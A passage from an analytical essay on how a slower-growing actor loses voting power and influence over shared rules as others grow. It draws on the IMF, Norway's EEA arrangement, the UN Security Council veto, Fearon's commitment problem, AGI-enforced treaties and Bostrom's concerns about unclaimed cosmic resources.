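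*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that Luxembourg had some voting power in the Council before 1973, though textbooks often conclude that it had none. When the Council acted without a proposal from the Commission, at least four of the six countries had to agree, in addition to the required number of votes. Luxembourg was then pivotal in one of the 32 ways the other five countries could vote, with Germany, France and Italy in favour and Belgium and the Netherlands against. The paper also considers a bloc in which Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg settle their position by majority and cast their five votes together. Luxembourg would then be pivotal in 6 of the 32 cases even on Commission proposals, where it was otherwise powerless, and its two partners would be pivotal as often as before. A small member can therefore gain a lot from a bloc that holds together, as it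 can in bargaining.

A falling share can have an equally abrupt effect. Suppose three members have votes in proportion to their wealth, and a decision needs more than half the votes.

| Shares of the vote | Who can pass a decision |
|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | Any two members |
| 49%, 49%, 2% | Any two members |
| 51%, 47%, 2% | The largest member alone |

The smallest member can fall from 25% to 2% without losing any voting power, since the others still need a partner. If the largest then grows from 49% to 51%, the smallest loses all its power, even though its own share has not changed. A small actor whose share declined for decades without any loss of influence could wrongly conclude that it had nothing to worry about.

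### The American veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and gives richer members more votes. The United States has 16.5%, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. Under the rules set out in the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*, three fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, must accept any change to the Fund's founding treaty. The other members have 83.5% between them, so they cannot amend the treaty without American consent. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14%, just too little to block anything that needs 85%.

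An older report, the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, put the American share at 17.43%. It has since fallen by about a percentage point without affecting the veto, but a further fall of just over 1.5 points would end it. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) says the United States let its voting share decline to make room for new members and reduce its financial commitment, while protecting its veto over major decisions. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* notes that an agreed increase in members' contributions would not change the American voting share.

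Votes can lag far behind wealth. China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but it has only about 6% of the votes at the IMF. This lag can protect a member in relative decline, which may keep more votes than its wealth would now earn. The protection is incomplete, though, because a dissatisfied newcomer can go elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service reports that China's frustration with its voting share is widely thought to have encouraged it to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. Countries that kept their share of votes at the IMF and the World Bank could do little about how the new bank would lend.

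GlobalCapital points out that one country can gain voting power at the IMF only at the expense of others, because the shares always total 100%. Such voting power is a positional good, like a lakeside cottage, so growth cannot give everyone more influence.

A veto also does less than its holder may want. The IMF approves loans and makes many other decisions by simple majority, so the United States needs allies to block them. It needs even more allies to pass anything that requires 85%. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research by Dennis Leech, who found that America's voting power is much greater than its share of the votes but falls steeply as the required majority rises. If decisions required 100% of the votes, the smallest member could block one as easily as the United States. A veto might satisfy a restrained actor that wants to be left alone,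 but an actor that wants others to stop polluting its lakes needs a majority.

### Choosing among agreements that benefit everyone

Large actors can often shape rules without outvoting anyone. Two countries that broadcast on the same radio frequencies both suffer interference, and both gain if they agree on who uses which. Suppose one plan would give country A a gain of 10 and country B a gain of 4, and another would give A 4 and B 10. Both plans lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements that cannot be improved for one party without harming another. Neither plan is better for both countries, so they cannot settle which to adopt through cleverness.

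In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that relative power usually determines which shared rules countries adopt. He examined radio and television broadcasting, radio spectrum allocation, telecommunications, and remote sensing (observing the Earth from aircraft or satellites). When countries only needed to avoid an outcome that all of them disliked, they agreed fairly easily. They fought harder when they preferred different agreements, often after a new technology had changed their relative power. Krasner found that bargaining power explained the outcome of those disputes better than information or the design of institutions did.

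The persistence argument can account for part of this. If A grows and gets its preferred plan, B still gains 4 compared with having no agreement. But B might have gained 10 if it had been the stronger party. If A's plan replaces an older one that favoured B, B loses 6 of what it already had.

Krasner's other finding is more worrying for a shrinking actor. Where power was very unequal and countries disagreed about basic principles, they made no agreement, and the stronger states did as they pleased. In remote sensing, for example, a country that objects to foreign satellites photographing its territory may be unable to stop them. It keeps everything it owns but has no say in what others may observe.

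### Agreements that leave some members worse off

Lloyd Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a country may join an agreement voluntarily and still be worse off than before the agreement existed. Once other countries have gone ahead, joining may only be better than staying outside. He calls the advantage of countries that can go ahead without the rest "go-it-alone power".

An invented example makes the reasoning clearer. Two large countries are considering a common market, and a small neighbour sells to both.

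| Situation | Combined wealth of the large countries | Wealth of the small country |
|---|---|---|
| No common market | 100 | 10 |
| Common market without the small country | 108 | 6 |
| Common market with the small country | 110 | 8 |

The small country would like everything to stay as it was, but it cannot choose that. If the others go ahead, their firms start buying from each other and the small country's exports fall. It then applies to join, because 8 is better than 6. Every country has signed freely, but the small one has still lost a fifth of its wealth. Its neighbours would have gained from their common market whether or not it joined, so they did not need to threaten it with force, as in Powell's model, or with a closed road.

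Gruber applies the argument to European monetary union and to NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. When Mexico asked for a free-trade agreement, the United States and Canada already had one, which gave Canadian firms an advantage in the American market. Mexico could no longer choose the situation before 1989, when they had no such advantage. It is hard to establish whether Mexico would have preferred that situation, since its government also wanted to lock in its own economic reforms. The strength of Gruber's account depends on judgements like this about what each government would have wanted if the others had done nothing.

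More generally, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (Gruber, 2004) argues that the preferences that count most belong to participants who are least unhappy without an agreement, or who can eliminate the status quo as an option. An earlier version, *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations* (Gruber, 2003), adds that powerful founders may still treat the losers with some care. They often leave rules flexible so that reluctant members can soften the terms later, which makes those members less likely to challenge the whole arrangement. For example, the European Monetary System, which preceded the euro, let members adjust their exchange rates periodically. A small member may therefore get some relief, as long as its discontent could cause trouble.

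The losers could in principle form an alliance of their own. International relations scholars call this balancing, and Gruber tries to explain why states now do less of it. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, the political scientist Richard Rosecrance praises its account of why states join institutions but disagrees with its explanation for the decline of balancing.

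The global minimum tax on large companies works much as Gruber describes. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that such companies should pay at least 15% on their profits everywhere. If a country charges less, others can collect the difference, even if that country never signed. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large multinationals in 2025, because other governments would otherwise have collected the money. Bermuda may not have lost overall, since it now has the revenue, but it could no longer offer these companies a lower tax. The United States had much more choice. After it threatened retaliatory taxes on foreign companies and investors, the other countries agreed in January 2026 to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main parts of the system.

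### Standards that spread by being popular

Shared rules sometimes take hold without negotiation. David Singh Grewal, who wrote *Network Power* (2008), studies standards, such as languages, measurements and trade rules, which become more useful as more people adopt them. He explains in Public Ethics Radio's *Transcript of Episode 8, David Singh Grewal on Network Power* (2009) that a popular standard can displace its alternatives even though each person chooses to adopt it.

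Suppose that two regions use different standards, and that each standard is worth 1 to a user for every million people who use it. The local standard is worth an extra 5 because it suits local conditions, while the foreign one is worth an extra 2. When each has 10 million users, the local standard is worth 15 and the foreign one is worth 12. If the foreign region then grows to 20 million people, its standard is worth 22, and users of the local standard have a reason to switch even though theirs is still worth 15.

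Each person who switches to the foreign standard makes the local one less useful to those who stay. If 9 million switch, the local standard is worth 6 to each of the remaining million. If everyone switches, the foreign standard is worth 32 to each of them, more than twice what they had before. In that case, the other region's growth has made most people better off, and the losers are those who cannot switch or who valued the old standard for its own sake. Grewal thinks the global position of English no longer depends on its native speakers, since other people would go on using it with each other. He does not blame the decline of smaller languages on a global language alone, and suggests that sharing the cost of teaching second languages would help protect them.

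His clearest case of deliberate planning is the Multilateral Agreement on Investment. Rich countries that invested abroad began negotiating it among themselves in 1995 and expected developing countries to join later, one at a time. Some negotiators explained that a small group like this could agree on stricter rules. A poor country would then have had to accept terms it had not helped to write or risk losing investment. Protests ended the negotiations in 1998, so the strategy was never tested.

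In *Review Essay*, Tiffany Wong finds Grewal's central idea rather obvious because people have always conformed to powerful standards. That is a fair complaint about the book's originality, but it also suggests that the effect is common and that a restrained actor should expect it whenever its neighbours become much more numerous.

### Norway and the European Union

Norway is about as rich and secure as a small country can be. Its 5.6 million people own a state investment fund worth roughly $2 trillion. But Norway is also a rule-taker, meaning it must in practice follow rules it had no vote in making.

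Norwegian voters rejected membership of the European Union's predecessor in 1972 and of the EU itself in 1994. Since 1994 Norway has taken part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area. In return, it adopts the EU's laws on that market. Norwegian experts can advise the European Commission while it drafts these laws, but Norway has no vote on them in the Council or the European Parliament. It has kept control of its farming and fisheries policies, which mattered a great deal to opponents of membership.

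*Outside and Inside* (official Norwegian report NOU 2012:2), the government's first full review of these arrangements, found that Norway had taken on about three quarters of the EU's rules through the EEA and other agreements. Around 170 of Norway's roughly 600 statutes contained law that came from the EU. The review committee judged that the arrangements had generally served Norway's economy and other interests well. It regarded the lack of a vote as their most serious problem, and it found that Norwegians had little public debate about the rules they were adopting.

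In its 2024 report, NOU 2024:7, a second committee also concluded that the EEA had served Norway well. It compared the agreement with the EU's arrangements with Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and found that none would give Norwegian firms such good access to the single market. But the EU was increasingly using its market rules to pursue climate, industrial and security policy, which made it harder for Norway to tell what it would have to adopt and easier for it to be left out. The committee recommended that Norway try to influence EU laws earlier.

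Norway can formally refuse a new EU law, but the EU may then suspend the related part of the EEA agreement. In 2011 the Norwegian government announced that it would reject a directive opening letter delivery to more competition, but a new government accepted it two years later. In January 2025 a dispute over EU energy laws broke up the governing coalition. Following the rules also does not guarantee access to the market. In November 2025 the EU restricted imports of ferroalloys, which steelmakers use, and did not exempt Norway despite the agreement.

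A vote might not let Norway change EU laws much. Most decisions in the Council now need the support of 55% of the member countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. Norway would have little more than 1% of that population, so its vote would seldom decide the outcome. But as a member it could veto changes to the EU's treaties and common tax rules, and its ministers would be present while others worked out compromises. Norway's experience suggests that counting the votes a small country would decide leaves out much of what it loses by staying outside.

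Norway chose to follow EU rules without a vote on them when it could probably have joined the EU, so its lack of a vote does not come from a shrinking economic share. But its small size helps to explain why it adopts the EU's rules and not the reverse. The EU has about 80 times as many people, and its firms would lose much less than Norway's if the two markets separated.

Norway supports the persistence argument fairly well, because it remains one of the richest countries in the world even though other people make many of its rules. Norwegians can tolerate this partly because they want much the same as their neighbours from rules on food safety, working conditions and competition. An actor that had fallen behind because of unusual moral limits would more often face shared rules that forbade something it cared about or required something it could not accept.

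### Vetoes, equal votes and constitutional rights

Defenders of the persistence argument can answer that a unanimity rule would make every member pivotal, however small its share, so small parties would not have to rely on luck. The European Economic Community adopted an informal version in 1966, after France had boycotted the Council for months. Members agreed to keep negotiating whenever a decision threatened a country's vital interests, which in effect gave each country a veto. Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister, chaired the talks and proposed the compromise. Luxembourg gained a protection it could hardly have demanded alone, because France, a much larger country, had insisted on it.

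A veto protects its holder only from new rules. It would not have helped Norway against acid rain, because the damage came from what Britain was already doing. Others can also make an agreement that excludes the veto holder, as in Gruber's examples.

World trade talks provide evidence on how well unanimity works. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or GATT, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, both of which normally decided by consensus. Members bargained within the rules to launch rounds of negotiation, but relied on power to conclude them. The European Community and the United States dominated the agenda, and the results could be lopsided or even leave some members worse off.

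At the end of the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, the United States and the European Community joined the new body and withdrew from the old agreement. Other countries could still refuse the new rules, which included expensive ones on patents, but they would have lost the guaranteed access they already had to the two largest markets.

Those new rules also removed a country's veto over rulings against it. Grewal points out that under the GATT, a ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the losing country. Since 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member rejects it. Small countries can still block further agreements, however, and Grewal regards the repeated failure of the trade talks that began at Doha in 2001 as evidence that they have some say.

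Giving each member one vote also protects small parties from being outvoted because they have less wealth, but only while the membership stays the same. The International Whaling Commission gives every country one vote and requires a three-quarters majority to change its limits on hunting. Governments on both sides of the whaling dispute encouraged others to join, and the commission now has nearly 90 members, including Mongolia and several other landlocked countries. Giving each person an equal vote has the same weakness, as Hanson acknowledged in the case of immigrants to a democracy. The weakness would be extreme among the people Bostrom imagines, who exist as computer programs and could double their numbers within days by copying themselves.

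Norway protected itself better in the whaling case by lodging a formal objection to the commission's 1982 ban on commercial whaling. The objection exempted it from the ban, and it still hunts minke whales. A right to opt out works well when an actor wants to continue doing something itself, but it does not stop others from doing things that affect the actor.

Constitutional rights can protect even a minority that never wins a vote, as the Supreme Court's decision on Amish schooling did. But courts have to interpret those rights, and may do so in favour of a larger group. The American constitution allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), homeowners in Connecticut argued that taking their houses for a private redevelopment was not public use. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four, because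 the city expected the project to create jobs and tax revenue. The owners were entitled to the market price, which took no account of how much they wanted to stay. The project then fell through, and the land stood empty for years.

After the decision, more than 40 states changed their laws to make such takings harder. Tens of millions of homeowners could imagine losing their houses in the same way, and legislators had good reason to listen to them. A small group with an unusual kind of property would have had fewer sympathisers and might not have won such changes.

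## Keeping a voice in future institutions

An actor that expects to shrink relative to others can bargain better now than it will be able to later. For example, if ten families in a village want to dig a well and need money from all ten, one family could refuse to pay unless it gets a permanent veto over changes to the well's rules. Nobody would offer it those terms once the village had grown to a hundred families, but it would still have its veto if the original promise held.

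### Rights that outlast the strength behind them

Britain and France made a bargain of this kind in 1945. At the San Francisco conference, where fifty countries settled the United Nations Charter, many of the smaller ones objected to giving five countries, including Britain and France, permanent seats and a veto on the Security Council. The five would not accept a Charter without the veto. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy in front of the other delegates to show that rejecting the veto would mean losing the Charter.

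The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced about 6.5% of world output in 1950 and France about 4%. Each now produces a little over 2%, while India produces about 8% but has no permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Britain and France have kept their vetoes because two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council, must ratify any change to the Charter. Yokota (2026) points out in *Can majority support alone bring about Security Council reform?* that a majority in favour of reform does not remove that requirement. The veto also affects decisions that formally belong to other bodies. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Council's recommendation, and Deen (2026) complains in *Will the General Assembly Continue to be Subservient to the P-5* that the Assembly has refused to assert itself.

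A legal right can remain in force and still become harder to use. Britain and France last cast a veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a resolution against its invasion of Panama. They may have held back since then because a lone veto would draw attention to how much their position has changed, or because they have seldom been alone in wanting to block a resolution.

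The smallest American states have kept their position for even longer. The convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 gave every state two senators, and no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Delaware's share of the country's population has fallen from about 1.5% in 1790 to about 0.3% today, but it still has as many senators as California, which has nearly forty times as many people.

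Founders often sell most of their company's stock but keep shares with extra votes. The Ford family has had 40% of the votes at Ford since the company went public in 1956, though it now owns only about 2% of the stock. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, kept shares with ten votes each when their company went public in 2004.

A fixed percentage of the votes and a fixed number of votes per share have very different effects over time. Suppose the two actors from before, who start with equal wealth and grow at 2% and 5% a year, run an institution together. The slower-growing actor negotiates ten votes per unit of its wealth, while the faster-growing one gets one.

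| Years elapsed | Slower actor's share of wealth | Its share of votes with ten votes per unit | Its share of votes if fixed at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% | 40% |
| 50 | 19% | 70% | 40% |
| 100 | 5% | 36% | 40% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 3% | 40% |

The extra votes preserve the slower actor's majority for about 79 years. After that, its influence shrinks much as its wealth does. Google dealt with a version of this problem in 2014 by creating non-voting shares so that it could issue new stock without diluting its founders' control.

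### Leaving the old body behind

Before 1787 the small American states had an even stronger right than their later seats in the Senate. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, any one of the thirteen states could block an amendment. Rhode Island had used this power to stop a federal import duty. But the new Constitution was to take effect among the states that ratified it as soon as there were nine of them. Rhode Island stayed out until May 1790, when it joined by 34 votes to 32, days after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it. The other states never took away Rhode Island's veto, but formed a new union in which it had none.

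The political scientists Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, study the same manoeuvre among countries today. They use the term for cases in which a dissatisfied coalition challenges one international institution by means of another, either by shifting to an existing body or by creating a new one. The coalition combines what Albert Hirschman called exit and voice, since it often stays in the old body while supporting the new one. They describe several ways a dispute can go after a coalition has failed to change an institution from within:

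- If the coalition has no alternative to the institution, the old arrangement persists.
- If it has an alternative, can credibly threaten to use it, and nobody blocks reform, the institution adapts.
- If others doubt the threat, or a member with a veto blocks reform anyway, a rival institution becomes possible.

A veto therefore protects its holder well only while the other members have no other institution to join. Once they do, the holder may do better to give up some influence than to block every change and have them leave.

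The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a plausible example. In 2010 IMF members agreed to shift about 6% of voting shares towards emerging economies, but the change needed the approval of the United States, which did not give it until December 2015. China proposed the new bank in 2013. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, despite American objections, and France, Germany and Italy soon followed. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, ten days before the IMF reform took effect. Frustration with its share of IMF votes probably contributed to China's decision to propose the bank, though China might have wanted its own bank anyway.

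The new bank approved roughly $60 billion of projects in its first nine years, less than the World Bank Group now commits in a single year, and it has often lent alongside the World Bank. The American position in the older institutions has lost some of its value but kept most of it.

Countries with a Security Council veto have faced a similar problem. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia during the Kosovo conflict without the Council's authorisation, which Russia would have blocked. Morse and Keohane argue that this challenged the Council's monopoly on legitimising force and set a precedent for going around it. Russia still had its veto but could not use it to stop the bombing, because the decision was made in NATO, to which Russia did not belong.

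An actor can also lose an entrenched right if others decide that the right belongs to someone else. The Charter gave a permanent seat to China, and the government that had fled to Taiwan held it for more than twenty years after the Chinese civil war. In October 1971 the General Assembly voted by 76 to 35 to recognise the government in Beijing as China's only lawful representative. The government in Taipei lost its veto without any amendment to the Charter.

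### The Security Council in 2025 and 2026

Attempts to change the Council itself have made little progress. About 60 delegations spoke in a General Assembly debate in late 2025, and nearly all wanted some kind of reform. According to the United Nations' *True Security Council Reform Crucial to Regaining Public Trust*, Russia favoured more seats for developing countries but insisted that the current permanent members keep all their privileges. France wanted to limit the veto in cases of mass atrocities. The African countries asked for at least two permanent seats, with vetoes if the veto continues, while a group led by Italy opposed giving the veto to any other country.

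On 28 July 2026 the Assembly carried the negotiations on Security Council reform over to another session. IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) reports that India's ambassador counted seventeen cycles of talks without a result. The article largely blames Italy's group of 13 countries, which includes Pakistan and refuses to negotiate from a written text until there is consensus. India and its allies reply that members cannot reach consensus without a text. In September Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, which support one another's claims to permanent seats, expressed "strong concern" and promised to approach other groups and forums, according to IANS's *G4 ministers express 'strong concern' over failure of UNSC reforms process* (2026). A month later China opposed any alternative forum for the talks, as Xinhua reported in *UN Security Council reform should address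 over-representation of developed countries* (2026). *Massa veto* (Sevryuk and Kostina, 2026), a more hopeful article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, predicted the first understandings by the end of the year.

An entrenched right is safer when the people who resent it cannot agree on a replacement. Britain and France have thus hardly needed to defend their vetoes on the UN Security Council. Some of the strongest resistance to new permanent seats comes from countries with no veto of their own, such as Italy, which would fall behind Germany, and Pakistan, which would fall behind India.

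Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, recommends that UN members prepare for a conference to review the whole Charter. Two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's 15 members could call one, so no permanent member could veto the meeting. The Assembly decided in 1955 to hold such a conference at an appropriate time but still has not done so. Ryan considers the prospects for amendment bleak because the five permanent members would still have to ratify any change, but thinks a conference would put them under public pressure to respond.

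The challengers would also struggle to build a rival, because the Council can make decisions that bind all 193 UN members, and a new body would need nearly all of them to accept its authority. Governments are more likely to start routinely ignoring the Council, which would leave the veto worth little. In January 2026 António Guterres, the Secretary-General, warned that outdated structures lose legitimacy. He added, in remarks reported by the news agency PTI, that those who cling to privileges today risk suffering for it tomorrow.

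### Why a rising party cannot promise to leave a bargain alone

A rising party and a declining one might both gain from a settlement that neither would ever reopen. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains that they may fail to reach one even if they understand each other's aims and strength perfectly. The obstacle is a commitment problem, which arises when a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise it will later have reason to break.

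Fearon's model concerns two states that divide something valuable in every period. Suppose it is worth 1 a year, and each state values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit now. The whole stream of benefits is then worth 10. State A is rising. It would have a 30% chance of winning a war against state B this year and a 70% chance from next year on. A war would cost B 2, and the winner would take everything from then on. We can work out what B will do by starting with next year:

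1. Next year, war would give B a 30% chance of 10, minus the cost of 2, or 1 in all. A can therefore keep the peace by leaving B just 0.1 a year, which is also worth 1 in total.
2. This year, A can offer B at most the whole benefit of 1. B's income from next year on is worth 0.9 today, so peace gives B at most 1.9.
3. War this year would give B a 70% chance of 10, minus 2, which is 5. B attacks.

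Both states would have preferred a permanent division that gave B 0.6 a year and A 0.4. B would have received 6 in total and A 4, while A can expect at most 3 from the war. But B has no reason to believe that A would stick to it, because a year later A could demand 0.9 and B would have to accept.

In general, B attacks if it expects a large enough decline relative to its cost of war. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, *δ* is the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's, and *c* is B's cost of war, B attacks when *δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)². In the example, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.02, so B attacks.

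Fearon emphasises that the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger, not necessarily an invasion. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, for instance, nobody expected it to invade the United States. In Fearon's account, the Americans fought to stop Iraq from gaining enough control over the world's oil to drive hard bargains with countries that depended on it.

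The oil example involves a kind of leverage that the model leaves out. In the model, A can demand more only because B would probably lose a war, so A's leverage disappears if nobody can gain by attacking. Control of oil would have given Iraq leverage through prices, even over countries with perfectly defended borders.

### When the only threat is to leave

Strong defences make peaceful bargains more durable. Suppose two parties, A and B, must divide something, and each would lose a tenth of its value by fighting. If A has a 70% chance of winning when it attacks first and a 50% chance when B does, A will attack unless it gets at least 60%, and B will attack if A gets more than 60%. Only one division keeps the peace. If defence has the advantage, so that A's chance is 30% when it attacks first and 70% when B does, any division that gives A between 20% and 80% is safe from attack. An old settlement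 that favours the declining party can then survive a large change in relative strength, as long as force is the only threat to it.

Even if neither party can use force, each can still leave. A and B run an institution that produces benefits of 12 a year. Alone, A could produce 2 a year and B could produce 4, so cooperation yields a surplus of 6. If they split the surplus equally, A gets 5 and B gets 7. Some years later, A has grown and could get 6 by building its own institution. The surplus is now only 2, and an equal split gives A 7 and B 5. B has lost 2 a year to A, although A threatened only to leave.

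The commitment problem therefore remains without force, but it does less damage. B always gets at least the 4 it could have on its own, whereas a victorious army could take everything. B also has no reason to break off relations early, since each year's deal is better for it than none. But that 4 can shrink if A takes the other members with it, as in Gruber's example of the common market.

B may still refuse cooperation that would speed A's rise. Suppose sharing a technology would raise the institution's output from 12 to 13 a year, but also let A get 6 a year by itself. After an equal split of the new surplus, B would get 5.5, compared with 7 if it kept the technology secret. B therefore keeps it secret, and the two forgo a gain of 1 a year because A cannot credibly promise B a larger share. Powell (2006) finds that the same basic mechanism underlies both preventive wars and conflicts over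 bargains that, like this one, change the parties' future bargaining power.

A could make its promise more believable by putting money at risk. Assadi discusses a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing environmental treaties should deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they break the rules. If A can gain 2 a year by reopening the bargain and the interest rate is 5%, the deposit has to be worth at least 40, more than three years of the institution's output. A also has to add to the deposit if A's outside opportunities improve, and someone A can't influence has to hold the money.

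B can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for payment now instead of a promise for later. Money it has already received becomes part of its secure holdings, and A cannot renegotiate it. Fearon describes something similar in older European diplomacy, where states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Upfront payment works for losses that money can compensate for, but it does not help an actor that wants a lasting say over what others do.

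### Bargains that might last indefinitely

Some writers think future technology could make promises far more binding. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that events within our lifetimes could shape the world for as long as civilisation lasts. It responds to the objection that, unless we go extinct, the effects of what we do now will eventually fade.

Its main example is a constitution enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can. A dominant power could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, give it control over the police and the army, and store copies in many places. The power could periodically reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted from their goals. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI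 systems would obey it. A rising country could then bind its future self, which it cannot do in Fearon's model. A declining country that was still strong when such treaties first became possible might secure a permanent vote.

The essay also argues that temporary power can become permanent. A government that is secure for ten years might use them to secure itself for the next twenty, then use those twenty to prepare for the next forty. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It suggests that the American founders may have achieved something like it for some of their values, if the United States leads in AI and builds its constitutional ideals into the institutions that follow. Assadi notes that John Adams predicted in 1787 that America's institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and that a country that started out wrong would return to the right path only by accident.

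People have long tried and failed to control the future, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could do so permanently. Forethought replies that past rulers failed because they died, could not choose their successors' values, and faced unexpected inventions and foreign rivals, all of which advanced technology might overcome. History could be unpredictable now and still settle eventually, as a roulette ball does. This answers the claim that permanent control is impossible, but it gives us little idea of how likely such control is, since that depends on several technologies working as hoped.

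Assadi gives a reason to distrust machines that former rivals build together to enforce a treaty. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest but secretly cheated. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Distance may be another obstacle. A reader responding to a discussion of Forethought's essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, doubted that settlements around different stars could stay in close enough contact to keep from drifting apart.

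A restrained actor that is cautious about AI may already have lost much of its share by the time anyone can build such a treaty, and the fastest-growing party would then have little reason to grant it a permanent vote. The restrained actor could also regret a permanent bargain made in ignorance. *Better Futures*, the series that includes Forethought's essay, lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open.

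### What an early bargain is worth

An actor that asks for a permanent right usually has to give up something in return, such as money or territory that would have helped it grow. Suppose a veto would be worth 3 a year to the actor for as long as the institution mattered, while refusing the bargain could get it a larger share later, worth 60 in total. If there is a 2% chance each year that the others will abandon the institution, the veto lasts 50 years on average and is worth 150. If the chance is 10%, it lasts ten years on average and is worth 30. Ignoring interest, the early bargain is better whenever the annual chance of abandonment is below 5%.

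Some past bargains have lasted much longer than others. Rhode Island's veto under the Articles of Confederation lasted about eight years. Britain and France got permanent seats on the Council of the League of Nations in 1920, but Japan and Germany announced their withdrawal in 1933, and the League had little influence by the time it dissolved in 1946. The Security Council veto has lasted 81 years so far, and Delaware's equal vote in the Senate more than two centuries.

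Much of the difference depends on how easily others can leave and take with them what made the institution valuable. American states cannot lawfully leave the Union, and eleven that tried lost a war over it. A shareholder who dislikes the Ford family's votes can sell, but the buyer takes the same place and the family keeps its control over the factories. Countries can join a new development bank far more easily. A restrained actor should therefore pay more for a vote over a river, a road network or a company's assets than for one in an organization whose members can easily regroup elsewhere.

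The value of a veto also depends on whether the actor already knows what it will need to block. The families who dug the well can name the rules they care about, and a permanent veto over those rules may be worth more to them than owning more of the village. But that veto gives them no say in an electricity grid that nobody has yet thought of. Wealth can buy a place in whichever institution turns out to matter, so a larger later share is worth more to an actor that expects important decisions to move to institutions it cannot predict.

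## Resources nobody owns yet, and what the actor wants

The families who dug the well may keep their houses, water and veto while a faster-growing family fences off all the empty land around the village. That family has taken nothing from them. Whether they have lost anything depends on whether they would ever have used the land and whether they care what happens to it.

Bostrom thinks a minority with secure holdings can still lose almost everything. He fears that its more efficient competitors would consume space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes. Strict property rights might limit them to things the minority did not already own, and the minority might claim some new territory. Eventually, though, the more efficient agents would have reached everywhere else first.

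The unclaimed resources are enormous. Nearly everything anyone owns today is on or near Earth, while Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated in 2013 that spacecraft from Earth could eventually reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars.

Competitors can also increase the total resources available. Bostrom accepts that agents who don't care about enjoyment could be beneficial on balance if they increased the total, even if the minority's share fell. His example is property-owning robots without feelings. If such robots raise the total from 100 to 1,000 and the minority's share falls from 10% to 5%, the minority's holdings rise from 10 to 50.

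Whether a rival enlarges the total depends on what would have happened without it. A factory makes goods that would not otherwise exist. But if a rival reaches an empty star a thousand years before the minority would have, it adds a thousand years of use, and the minority loses the billions of years that follow. Bostrom's concession therefore applies better to rivals that make new things than to rivals that merely arrive early.

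### Modest aims and unlimited aims

Suppose an actor owns one star, and another 10²⁰ are unclaimed. It could end up with half of them, or with 0.3%, the share the slower of our two original actors had after two centuries. The table compares these outcomes for actors with different aims, counting only what each gains beyond its first star. For the last column, the actor chooses between getting 0.3% for certain and a gamble that yields either half of the unclaimed stars or none. The column gives the highest risk of getting none that the actor would accept.

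| What the actor wants | Benefit of 0.3%, compared with half | Risk it would run to get half |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand stars, and no more | 100% | 0% |
| Its own consumption, with logarithmic utility | 89% | 11% |
| As many stars as possible, each worth as much as the last | 0.6% | 99.4% |

Gaining half the stars would increase an actor's wealth by about 19.7 factors of ten, and gaining 0.3% of them by about 17.5, so the smaller share gives an actor with logarithmic utility 89% of the benefit. For such an actor, the difference between the two shares is small compared with the gain from either. But it would mind a great deal if it had to give up the same proportion of its current wealth, because dividing its wealth by 167 reduces its utility by the same amount however much it owns.

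Bostrom's own concern is broader than any row of the table, since he judges how well everyone's resources are used. Suppose a star is worth 1 in the minority's hands and *v* in its rivals' hands. If the minority's share is *s*, the average star is worth *s* + (1 − *s*)*v*. When *v* is zero, the total value is proportional to the minority's share, and a fall in that share from half to 0.3% removes more than 99% of the value. When *v* is one half, the same fall lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.50, a loss of a third. If rivals would use the stars just as well, nothing is lost. An actor with this kind of aim therefore needs to know how well its rivals would use resources, as well as how fast they are growing.

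*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* draws a related distinction between "easygoing" moral views, on which a wide range of futures are nearly as good as the best one, and "fussy" views, on which only a narrow range are. Under total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, value has no upper limit because more resources can always support more happy people.

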